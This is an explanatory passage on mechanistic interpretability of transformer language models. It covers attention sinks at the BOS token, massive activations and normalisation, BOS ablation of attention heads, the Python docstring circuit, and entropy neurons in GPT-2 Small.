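This smoothing probably explains why changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the other tokens' vectors more without BOS. When a head can't attend to BOS, it gives the changed word some weight at many later positions. Those positions then carry part of the change into the next layer, where other tokens attend to them.

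Another test used requests to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. At the last layer, the token vectors were closer to their average without BOS than with it, and this difference grew with the length of the list.

Barbero and colleagues present these results as evidence that the sink prevents over-mixing. But Gemma 7B without BOS has a perplexity of 311 million, so they are comparing a working model with one that can no longer predict text. Removing BOS does cause the smoother maps and the spreading change in this model, though it is unclear how much of either is due to the missing sink and how much to a general breakdown.

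### How normalisation passes on an edit

Editing the BOS state avoids some of these problems because it leaves the text and word positions unchanged. The edit still affects the whole model, and normalisation determines how it does so.

GPT-2 Small is a convenient example. At position zero, coordinate 447 of the residual stream reaches about 3,000, while most of the other 767 entries are small. Treating it as the only large entry, the standard deviation of the vector is about

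$$\frac{3000}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 108$$

LayerNorm divides every entry in the BOS token's vector by a number roughly proportional to the massive entry, so a massive entry of 3,000 becomes about 28 and an ordinary entry of 2 becomes about 0.02. Doubling the massive entry to 6,000 would also double the divisor, so the massive entry would still become about 28, but the ordinary entry would shrink to about 0.01.

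A neuron at position zero therefore receives nearly the same input in every text, set mainly by its weights on the massive coordinates. If an edit removes the massive entries, the normalization divisor falls to the size of an ordinary entry. The entry of 2 then becomes roughly 1 after normalization, about fifty times larger than before, and the neuron begins to respond to the vector's remaining entries.

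At later positions the edit works indirectly. It changes the key and value vectors of position zero, and so the output of every head that attended there. For a head at position $i$, the change is

$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \left(A'_{ij}v'_j - A_{ij}v_j\right)$$

where the primes mark quantities after the edit. A neuron at position $i$ reads the residual stream with these changes added, divided by a new normalisation factor. Its activation can therefore change even if its input weights have nothing to do with BOS.

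### Small edits in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that GPT-2's sink depends on the positional embedding and hardly at all on the first token's embedding. Removing that token's embedding left 99.7% of the attention in place.

The first MLP computes a signal from each positional embedding. Swapping this signal between the first two positions reduced attention to position zero to 6.2% of its usual level. Swapping the raw positional embeddings at the same point instead left attention at 99.0% of its usual level. Later heads therefore find the first position using the vector that the MLP has built rather than the original positional embedding.

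Coordinate 447 is the largest part of that vector. On one short prompt, raising its normalised value at position zero by 0.1 increased attention to BOS in 99.9% of the combinations of head and position from layer 4 to layer 11, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The edit has to come after normalisation, because otherwise the divisor would cancel most of the change and LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean would shift every other coordinate.

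The effect is uniform because the edit adds a small multiple of one row of the key matrix to the BOS key. From layer 4 onward, almost every query has a positive dot product with that row, so almost every score for BOS rises. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B show the same tendency at their own largest coordinates.

### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues made a much larger edit in Llama 3 8B. They kept the BOS token at position zero but discarded what the first layer's MLP writes there. In symbols, the vector that leaves the layer becomes

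$$x'_{\text{BOS}} = x_{\text{BOS}} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

with the MLP's term missing. The BOS vector is normally at least a hundred times longer than those of other tokens. After the edit it stayed within a factor of two. The sink rate, normally between 85% and 100% in the affected layers, fell to zero at every depth.

They also measured the entropy of the token vectors at each layer. The calculation treats these vectors as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and computes

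$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is low when most of the total squared length lies along one direction. It dropped to 0.02 bits in the middle layers of the unedited model, but stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits with the edit.

One very long vector is enough to cause the drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest share satisfies

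$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with BOS. Suppose a text has 63 words with vectors of length 1, and a BOS vector of length 100. Then BOS alone supplies $10000/10063$, or 99.4%, of the total. With a BOS vector of length 2, it supplies 6%.

The paper describes the low entropy as compression of the model's representations. But in the example, the entropy would be close to zero even if the 63 word vectors all pointed in different directions. This suggests that the low entropy in the middle layers comes mostly from BOS, so it doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the words.

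In other models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove the MLP's contribution in more than one layer, two in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M. They mention exceptions in which sinks persisted although the entropy no longer fell. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can have sinks without massive activations.

*A Refined Analysis* measured how such edits affect predictions. It replaced massive activations, at the layer where they first appeared, with either zero or their average over other texts. The edit covered position zero and any other token with massive activations. All the runs in the table include BOS.

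| Model | Perplexity, unedited | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |

Setting the activations to their average did no harm in these models, so how the activations vary from text to text is unimportant. Llama 2 and Mistral, however, depend on the constant value. Removing the BOS token barely harms either model, but setting a few activations in the residual stream to zero makes both break down.

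Even zeroing the massive activations has little effect on GPT-2. The paper found no clear property that separates models that depend on their massive activations from those that don't. In GPT-2, later MLPs may partly compensate for the zeroing. Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that these MLPs process the positional signal much as the first MLP does, though more weakly.

### Partial weakening

An edit can also weaken the sink without removing it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3 4B, which has no BOS token, so they edited whichever token came first. That token's massive activation appears abruptly in layer 7. In the layers after that, they took the token's input to the attention block and zeroed the coordinates with the largest learned scale in the normalisation step. This changes the token's keys and values but doesn't directly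 shorten its residual stream vector.

Masking 10% of the coordinates made attention to the first token less dominant, and a fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 53.77% to 54.32%. Masking 70% gave 54.17%. Masking all of them cut the score to 27.72%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

The last figure arises because setting every coordinate of the input to zero also makes the first token's key and value zero, unless the model adds learned constants. Every query then gives that token a score of 0. This makes it the invisible token from the softmax example, which can't draw most of an idle head's attention unless the head's other scores are strongly negative.

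Which coordinates were masked mattered more than how many. On PIQA, a test with two answers per question, the fine-tuned model scored 80.30%. Masking random coordinates reduced this to 56.02%, and masking those with the largest activations reduced it to 49.24%. Since masking the 70% of coordinates with the largest scales did little harm, the massive activations are probably among the remaining 30%. If so, the method mostly trims the rest of the first token's vector and leaves intact the entries that make it a sink. Shi and colleagues instead describe the method as suppressing the dominant dimensions.

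The improvements are also small. In the comparison of masking methods, Shi and colleagues used the masking rate that gave the best score on each benchmark, which favours a positive result. The method slightly lowered all five scores when applied without further training to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about the sink. Masking every coordinate only at test time lowered the average over five benchmarks from 64.43% to 37.89%, but a model fine-tuned with the full mask reached 62.24%. Most of the damage therefore came from removing the first token's usual state without training the model to adapt. A model can learn to do without that state, at least on these tasks.

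### Giving BOS something to carry

In an edit called BOS Summary, Zhu and colleagues let BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer to make position zero informative.

They first checked whether the BOS vector then differed between prompts. With $x_i$ for the BOS vector on prompt $i$ and $\bar{x}$ for the average over $N$ prompts, they computed

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i - \bar{x}\|}{\|\bar{x}\|}$$

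In two Qwen models that process images and text, $D$ is normally close to zero at the first position. After the edit, it rose to the level of an ordinary prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and above that level in Qwen3-VL 8B. Matching the edited vector to its own prompt among 500 candidates reached a peak accuracy of 68% in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

In these models, the edit has probably weakened the massive activation as well as adding information, because $D$ rises to match that of an ordinary token. If the constant part of the vector had a length of 1,000 and the varying part a length of 10, $D$ would be only about 0.01, so the constant part can no longer dominate. A weaker massive activation would also explain why later heads attend less to that position.

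Attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 8B but by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the attention that left the first token went to the image in the Gemma models and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL.

Llama improved more than Qwen3-VL despite a smaller drop in attention to BOS. Its average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.20% to 60.86%, while Qwen3-VL's average on four image benchmarks rose from 77.26% to 78.62%. Both comparisons use the same step-by-step prompt with and without the edit. The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but a gain clearly doesn't require a large drop in attention to BOS. Llama may benefit because its heads still attend to BOS, which now carries useful information. Zhu and colleagues chose the edited layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data,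 and they did not isolate the two effects.

### Token, position and internal state

To separate the effect of the BOS token from the effect of its position, Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each and measured the sink rate at both positions.

| Model | Position zero, before / after swap | Sixteenth token, before / after swap |
|---|---|---|
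| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% / 91.8% | 0.0% / 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% / 88.6% | 0.0% / 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98.3% / 16.8% | 0.0% / 63.8% |

(The two rates can add up to more than 100%, because one head can give more than 0.3 of its attention to each place.)

When the BOS token is moved to the middle of the text, Mistral's attention sink largely moves with it. In the Llama models, BOS creates a sink at its new position, but the ordinary word at position zero is still a strong sink, so either the token or the position is enough to produce one.

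"Position" here refers more to being the first token in the attention calculation than to having a particular position number. These models mark positions by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first key the angle of a random later position, the sink rate in Llama 3.2 3B without BOS fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the first token always does, its sink rate rose from 0.1% to 74.2%.

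The sink also depends on the model's internal state, separately from the token and its position. In Queipo-de-Llano's edit of Llama 3 8B, the BOS token was in first position but no sink formed, because the MLP's contribution was missing. In Llama, then, either the BOS embedding or the first position can produce the same kind of internal vector, and later heads respond to that vector. When BOS is removed, the first position still produces it, and the model has rebuilt the sink by the third layer. A layer-20 neuron in a Llama model that behaves the same without BOS may therefore still depend on the sink.

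## How is a head switched off by forcing it to attend to BOS?

BOS removal and BOS-state editing affect every head that attends to position zero, while BOS ablation changes only the heads that a researcher chooses. At every position $i$ where the researcher forces a head to attend to BOS, the head writes

$$h_i^{\text{BOS}} = W_O\, v_{\text{BOS}}$$

instead of its normal output $h_i$. This vector is the same in every text, so the head no longer passes on anything about the words.

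### The procedure

Each row of a head's attention pattern contains the weights from one position to itself and all earlier positions. BOS ablation replaces one or more of these rows.

1. Run the model on a text with BOS at position zero, and record a neuron's activation or the probability of the correct next token.
2. Run the model on the same text again. Just after the chosen head's softmax, replace the row of each chosen position with a weight of 1 on BOS and 0 on every other token.
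3. Let the head apply the new weights to its usual value vectors and add the result to the residual stream.
4. Let all later layers recompute their attention, MLP outputs and normalisation.
5. Record the same quantity again, and average the difference over many texts.

Penzai, a software library for inspecting and changing neural networks, performs the second step with *KnockOutAttentionHeads*. The researcher supplies one number per head. A 1 leaves the head unchanged, a 0 sends all its attention to BOS, and a number in between blends the two patterns, so the researcher can turn a head down gradually.

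The attention row for position zero never changes, because the causal mask already puts all its weight on BOS. Ablating the head at every position therefore leaves the BOS token's own vector intact, including any massive activation. Zero ablation can damage that vector unless the researcher exempts position zero. If the text has no BOS token, the same code makes the head attend to the first word instead. The head's output may then depend on that word, especially in early layers, before the model has built its fixed vector at position zero.

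*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a "pattern-preserving" alternative for the fourth step. The experimenter records all attention weights in a normal run and imposes them on the later heads in the ablated run, so those heads receive altered content but can't change where they attend. The paper reports similar results with and without this restriction when head outputs were set to zero. But some heads mainly influence where later heads attend, and freezing the later attention weights would hide most of their effect.

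### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to BOS, token A and token B with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their value vectors are (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, let $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged, hold the normalisation fixed, and let a later neuron read the sum of the two coordinates. The head writes

$$0.1\,(0.2, 0) + 0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.8\,(0, 2) = (0.12,\ 1.6)$$

and the neuron receives 1.72 from it. Under BOS ablation the head writes (0.2, 0), and the neuron receives 0.2. Under zero ablation it receives 0. If the head's average output over some reference text is (0.3, 0.5), mean ablation gives 0.8.

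The same head might be idle at another position, with weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

| Intervention on the head | Neuron's input, active position | Neuron's input, idle position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| BOS ablation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Zero ablation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean ablation | 0.80 | 0.80 |

BOS ablation removes most of the signal at the active position and changes almost nothing at the idle one. Mean ablation more than triples the neuron's input at the idle position, because it adds signal that the head wasn't sending there. The general formula for the change under BOS ablation is

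$$h_i^{\text{BOS}} - h_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\,(v_{\text{BOS}} - v_j)$$

The sum leaves out BOS itself, so a head that already gives BOS 96% of its attention has only the remaining 4% to lose.

BOS ablation measures how much the neuron depends on what this head reads from the words of the text, which is 1.52 of the 1.72 here. Zero ablation measures the head's whole effect, including the constant 0.2 it writes when idle. Mean ablation measures the effect of the head's deviation from its average output, which is 0.92.

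*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over reference text and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. BOS ablation fits the same scheme if we use the head's idle output in place of the average. The choice of ablation can reverse a result. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, zeroing one head cut a feature's activation by 57%, but mean-ablating it raised the activation by 7%.

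Mean ablation also depends on the choice of reference text, which BOS ablation doesn't need. With the outputs given above, if the head in the example were active at 5% of the reference positions and idle at the rest, mean ablation would leave the neuron with an input of 0.33. If the head were active at half of them, the input would be 0.99.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses *mean ablation* to mean a different procedure, giving a head uniform attention so that position $i$ attends equally to itself and to each of the $i$ positions before it. In the example, this would leave the neuron with an input of 1.07. The head can no longer attend to some positions more than others, but it still writes an average of this text's value vectors, so its output carries some information about the words.

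Differences between ablations may be harder to see in a neuron's activation than in its input. If the rest of the model contributes −1 to the neuron in the example, its total input at the active position is 0.72 without intervention and −0.8, −1 or −0.2 under the three ablations in the table. The activation function maps all three negative inputs to values close to zero, so the ablations produce similar activations.

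### The idle-state assumption

BOS ablation treats $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$ as the head's output when it is inactive. This is reasonable only if the head often attends to BOS in ordinary text. $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$ must also be small for the ablation to bring the head's output close to zero.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that the median head's output from BOS in a GPT-2 Medium model was 19.4 times shorter than its average output from other tokens. The ratio is smaller for half of the heads. A head with a sizeable BOS output still writes a constant when ablated, though that constant may be its normal resting output.

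*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides some evidence that heads tend to attend to BOS where they are inactive. It identified the heads that a model uses for a modified addition task and found that many of them attend to BOS, mostly at positions with no causal role in the task.

Penzai's documentation warns that the ablation may be less effective for heads that never attend to BOS. Penzai's tutorial *induction heads 2B* shows how heads in one early layer of Google's Gemma 2B model attend to a sequence of random digits. One head attends mainly to the current token and another to the token two places back, while many others default to BOS. Forcing either of the first two heads to attend to BOS could give later layers an output they have rarely received. A simple check is to measure a head's average attention to BOS on ordinary text. The induction heads that Stolfo and colleagues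 ablated pass this check, with averages above 60%.

If a head normally attends to BOS when it is inactive, the ablation probably keeps the model's activations closer to those it normally produces than zero ablation does. During training, later layers received the head's BOS output at many positions and learned to work with it, but they may never have received an output of exactly zero.

A head may be unable to output zero, as the worked example shows. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output must lie in the triangle whose corners are the three value vectors. The BOS output is one of those corners. The point (0, 0) lies outside the triangle, so no attention pattern on this text could produce it. The average (0.3, 0.5) lies inside, but an average over other texts might not.

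Even when a head's output is common on its own, it can be part of an uncommon combination. For example, several induction heads usually respond together when a passage repeats. Ablating one of them gives later layers a mix of active and inactive heads that may have been rare in training.

### Origin in the docstring circuit

The method grew out of work on a small language model with four attention layers and no MLPs. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how this model predicts argument names in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. Suppose a function takes the arguments "size" and "files", in that order. After the docstring describes "size" and starts a new line with "param", the model should predict "files". On a version of the task with extra arguments, the model chose the right name 56% of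 the time, compared with 17% by chance.

Head 1.4, in the second layer, contributed in two places. At the comma after "size" in the function definition, it attended back to "size", and a head in the next layer then moved that information from the comma to "files". At the final "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head and attended to "size", the word after the earlier "param". Two heads in the last layer could then match the two copies of this information and pick out "files".

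Ablating head 1.4 only at the final "param" would leave its contribution at the comma intact, while ablating it at every position would remove both contributions. Freezing the last-layer heads' attention at its original weights would hide much of what head 1.4 does, because where those heads attend depends on its output.

To find out what makes the head switch between roles, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts made up of BOS, a test token, three different words and the test token again. When the test token was "param", the head attended from the second "param" to the word after the first "param". When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", the head attended only to BOS, which they interpreted as the head being inactive.

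Their main method was resample ablation, which replaced outputs with those from prompts that had different argument names. They did not yet use attention to BOS to switch heads off systematically, but they overwrote attention patterns in side experiments. One varied how much head 1.2 attended to BOS, and another made every token in head 0.5 attend only to itself. The change to head 0.5 reduced the correct argument's lead in score by less than 0.1, although resampling the head's output at important positions changed that lead by up to 1.1. Head 0.5 mostly transforms the embedding of the current token, so attention to BOS would be a poor model of its ordinary state.

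Stolfo and colleagues credit the docstring work for BOS ablation. The idea that a head attending only to BOS is inactive came from that work, but the systematic replacement and the name "BOS-ablation" came from a follow-up in November 2023.

### Three behaviours in one head

In the follow-up, the researchers examined what else head 1.4 does. They sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave them about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. The most common behaviour was attending to the few preceding tokens, followed by inactivity, defined as attending to BOS or the end-of-sequence token. Many rows fitted none of the simple behaviours, including about 87% of those for a new line followed by three or by seven spaces. In many of the unclassified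 rows, the head seemed to attend from one indented line break to an earlier one with a larger indentation.

The results also qualified the earlier experiment with short prompts by showing that the current token alone did not determine what the head attended to, so the wider context must matter too.

The researchers then built three sets of prompts that resembled code from the training data:

- The induction set had 120 prompts in which the head behaves like an induction head.
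- The indentation set had 50 prompts in which the head attends from an indented line break to an earlier, similar one.
- The previous-token set had 50 prompts with Python class definitions, in which the head attends from an opening bracket to the token before it.

In each set, they applied BOS ablation to head 1.4 at the position where it showed the behaviour and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

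| Prompt set | Correct top prediction, normal / ablated | Mean probability of correct token, normal / ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% / 25% | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| Indentation | 100% / 4% | 0.55 / 0.11 |
| Previous token | 100% / 80% | 0.87 / 0.40 |

The two measures rank the behaviours differently. The previous-token prompts lost the fewest correct top predictions, but the probability of their correct tokens fell the most, by 47 percentage points. Those tokens started with such a large lead that they often stayed first. On the induction prompts, a drop of only 19 points overturned most of the correct predictions.

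The researchers repeated the ablation at each of the other positions, one at a time. On the induction prompts, no single ablation lowered the probability of the correct token by 5 points or more. On the other two sets, the effect was negligible.

These position-by-position results support the claim that the head does several jobs. Ablating every position at once would have shown only that each kind of prompt needs the head at some position. Ablating one position lets us attribute the damage to one row of attention, and the row that mattered showed a different behaviour in each set of prompts. If head 1.4 were useful only for induction, overwriting its attention at the opening bracket should have made no difference.

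The small effects elsewhere are also evidence against a general breakdown, since a harmful replacement should do damage wherever researchers apply it. But this applies only to positions where the head was active. Where the head already attended to BOS, the ablation changed almost nothing, so a small effect there is uninformative. Ablating single positions can also miss information that reaches the prediction by two routes, because either route may be enough on its own.

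The prompt sets are narrow too. The 120 prompts in the induction set use only three pairs of attended and correct tokens, with variation in the surrounding text, so they are far from independent. The researchers designed all three sets to bring out a behaviour they had already seen. The results show that each behaviour can matter, but not how often it does in ordinary text.

### From the small model to larger ones

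The researchers suggest that the model uses one head for several purposes to save parameters, but their experiment did not test this explanation. They also made little progress in working out how the head implements the different behaviours. Limited capacity is plausible in this model. According to a comment on the docstring work, its residual stream has 512 entries, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code. A larger model might be less likely to use one head for several purposes.

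Larger models nevertheless seem to do the same. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues found a clear case in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, where one head attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct inside the head as well as in the text.

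Another head in the same model had seemed to specialise in multiple-choice answers. On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues found that the head also responds in sentiment classification and dialogue, but their best guess is that all of these are one general behaviour. Two of head 1.4's three attention patterns could likewise come from one mechanism, even though BOS ablation showed that each pattern affects predictions. For example, attending to an earlier, similar indentation might be a loose form of the matching that induction requires.

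If a head in a larger model has several jobs, overwriting its whole attention pattern removes them all at once, so a change in a prediction may come from a job that the researcher wasn't studying. The four-layer model has no MLP layers and therefore no neurons, so the follow-up could measure how head 1.4 affects later heads and the final prediction, but not how a head affects neurons.

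## What has BOS ablation shown about neurons?

Stolfo and colleagues used BOS ablation in GPT-2 Small to find which attention heads activate a small group of last-layer neurons. These entropy neurons change how confident the model is, mostly without changing which token it predicts. When a text repeats itself, one induction head, L5H1 (head 1 of layer 5), supplies more than half of the activation of neuron 11.2378. That finding holds up fairly well. The broader claim that induction heads activate the neuron and other heads don't is weaker, because it relies on a comparison with heads that the ablation may hardly have affected.

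### How entropy neurons lower confidence

The entropy of a prediction measures how widely the model spreads its probability. For probabilities $p_t$ over the vocabulary,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero when one token gets all the probability and highest when every token gets the same share.

Gurnee and colleagues gave these neurons their name in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, after looking through neurons with unusually large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large ones probably does something useful. Neuron 23.945, in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model, had the 15th-largest weights in the whole model. Yet its direct effect on the token scores varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Stolfo and colleagues measure this variation with

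$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|w_U^{(t)}\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

where $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix that produces the score of token $t$. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so a neuron with a very low LogitVar hardly changes the probabilities by this route.

An entropy neuron can change the token scores through the last LayerNorm, even though it has little direct effect on them. Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the scores. The effect drops sharply to near zero at around the 755th direction. The six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively in the last dozen, so the unembedding removes nearly everything they write. But LayerNorm comes before the unembedding, and its divisor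 depends on every direction, including these.

Suppose the residual stream, after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, is a vector of length 4. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, in the ignored directions, which makes the total length 5. LayerNorm's divisor therefore grows by a quarter, and every token score shrinks to 80% of its old value (leaving aside the constant that LayerNorm adds afterwards). Three tokens with scores of 6, 3 and 0 now have scores of 4.8, 2.4 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the top token's probability drops from 95% to 91% and the entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.33.

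To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting LayerNorm recompute its divisor and once holding the divisor at its original value. If TE is the average change in loss in the first case and DE in the second, then

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

is the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons the two effects hardly differed. For entropy neurons the share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models, where these neurons must also act in some other way.

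Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed number in every size of GPT-2, one block at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The models still predicted text nearly as well, but their entropy neurons no longer had any effect.

A common method for estimating a component's effect on the token scores misses this mechanism because it multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix but keeps the divisor from the original run. Baroni and colleagues found that for GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the estimate is off by about half the size of the true direct effect, on average. The error would be larger for an entropy neuron, since nearly all of its effect goes through the divisor.

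### Neuron 11.2378 on repeated text

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* showed that forcing an entropy neuron to a high value raises the entropy, although in some cases a higher activation lowered it. This doesn't establish that the model uses the neuron to raise entropy. Stolfo and colleagues therefore studied neuron 11.2378 at its natural activations. They clipped it by setting its activation back to its mean whenever it rose above the mean.

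On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly increases the loss where the model is right and reduces it where the model is confidently wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron fires there and keeps the loss from spiking.

Repeated text is a natural place for hedging, because a model that detects the repeat can assign very high probability to the next word. In one experiment, the model was given 100 tokens of web text written out twice. Its loss and entropy both fell steeply on the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, with changes among the largest in the layer.

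Clipping neuron 11.2378 on the second copy to its mean on the first reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model less confident in its copying. The absolute drop was small because the entropy on a repeat is already low. Clipping neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy. Entropy neurons can therefore either raise or lower confidence. Gurnee and colleagues had also found this in their GPT-2 Medium model, where a neuron in the second-to-last layer writes in nearly the opposite direction to 23.945 and lowers the entropy.

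Texts rarely repeat a hundred tokens word for word. In 1,000 web texts where a six-token phrase occurred twice, the pattern was the same but weaker, and clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%.

### Switching off the induction heads

None of this shows what makes the neuron fire. Induction heads are the obvious suspects, and Stolfo and colleagues picked the three with the highest prefix-matching scores. This score is the average attention that a token in the second copy gives to the token that came next in the first copy. For a passage of $L$ tokens written twice, it is

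$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} A_{L+j,\,j+1}$$

with positions counted from the first token after BOS. The top three heads, measured on repeated random tokens, were L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9.

They ablated these heads by forcing them to attend to BOS, one at a time and together, and averaged the activation of neuron 11.2378 over a hundred texts. Without ablation, the average on the second copy is about 9. Ablating L5H1 alone lowered it to about 4. Ablating L5H5 or L6H9 alone made no substantial difference, but ablating them along with L5H1 lowered the activation further, close to its level on the first copy.

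So the two weaker heads, L5H5 and L6H9, do contribute, but their effect only shows when L5H1 is also ablated. The heads seem partly redundant, since the neuron gets most of its usual input without the weaker two as long as L5H1 is intact. If the researchers had ablated only one head at a time, they would have concluded that the weaker two don't matter.

The baseline was six other heads, chosen at random from layers 5 and 6. Like the induction heads, these gave more than 60% of their attention to BOS on average, but their prefix-matching scores were below 0.1. Ablating them one at a time (six tests), in pairs (three tests) and in threes (three tests) had little effect on the neuron.

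Three more entropy neurons, 11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910, also lost much of their activation when L5H1 was made to attend to BOS. Neuron 11.2870 normally fires strongly on the first few tokens of the second copy and then subsides. Ablating L5H1 lowered its activation on those first tokens but raised it on the rest, so the head first excites the neuron and then suppresses it.

Stolfo and colleagues connect this with earlier work in which L5H1 appeared to specialise in long matches, where many tokens in a row have already repeated. A neuron that raises the entropy only at the start of a repeat would be useful, because a single matching word is weak evidence that the repeat will continue. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", for example, the next "Mr." may well come before a different name. A head that responds to long matches would explain why the neuron's activation falls later in the repeat,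 but it explains the early excitation less well, since there is hardly any match at that point.

Because the effect changes sign, an average reported over the whole second copy would mix positive and negative effects and might make L5H1 look unimportant to this neuron.

### A general signal of repetition

An induction head on repeated text could affect the neuron in two ways. It writes information about the word it has found, which helps the model predict that word. It may also write the same signal at every repeated position, indicating that the text is repeating.

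To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues ran a second experiment, mean attention output ablation, in which they replaced an induction head's output with its average over the second copy. Ordinary mean ablation instead averages over general text, where the head would be idle at most positions.

Write the output of L5H1 at position $i$ of the second copy as

$$h_i = h^{\text{BOS}} + g + t_i$$

where $h^{\text{BOS}}$ is its output when it attends only to BOS, $g$ is the difference between its average output on the second copy and $h^{\text{BOS}}$, and $t_i$ is whatever is left over and specific to that position. The experiments remove different parts of this sum.

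| What L5H1 writes on the second copy | Experiment | Mean activation of 11.2378 |
|---|---|---|
| $h^{\text{BOS}} + g + t_i$ | None | About 9 |
| $h^{\text{BOS}} + g$ | Mean attention output ablation | About 8 |
| $h^{\text{BOS}}$ | BOS ablation | About 4 |

BOS ablation lowers the activation of neuron 11.2378 by about 5 units, and adding back $g$ alone restores about 4 of them. Since $g$ is constant, it carries no information about which word the head has found at a given position, so most of the head's influence on the neuron doesn't depend on that word.

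The model may not need to encode this signal in any special way. If the value vectors of ordinary words share some direction, a head will write a similar component whenever it attends to a word instead of BOS. If the head attends to words mainly when it finds a repeat, the presence of that component indicates repetition. Nobody has tested whether $g$ arises this way.

The signal $g$ is not enough by itself to make the neuron fire. Stolfo and colleagues made the same replacement on the first copy, where nothing has repeated yet and the induction heads have found no match, and the neuron's activation hardly changed. They suggest that a later component combines the induction signal with one from duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and fires only when it gets both.

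A simpler explanation is that the signal may also reach the neuron on the first copy, but the activation function hides its effect because the neuron's input stays negative. If other components contributed 4 units on the second copy and −6 on the first, adding 5 units from L5H1 would bring the input to 9 on the second copy and −1 on the first, where the neuron would stay inactive. Recording the neuron's input as well as its activation would show whether the signal had any effect on the first copy.

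The head affects the neuron mostly indirectly. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each earlier component's output by the neuron's input weights, both on repeated text and on the same text with its first half replaced by unrelated words, and compared the results. The induction heads contributed strongly and directly to neuron 11.2870. For the other five neurons, the largest changes came from head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10.

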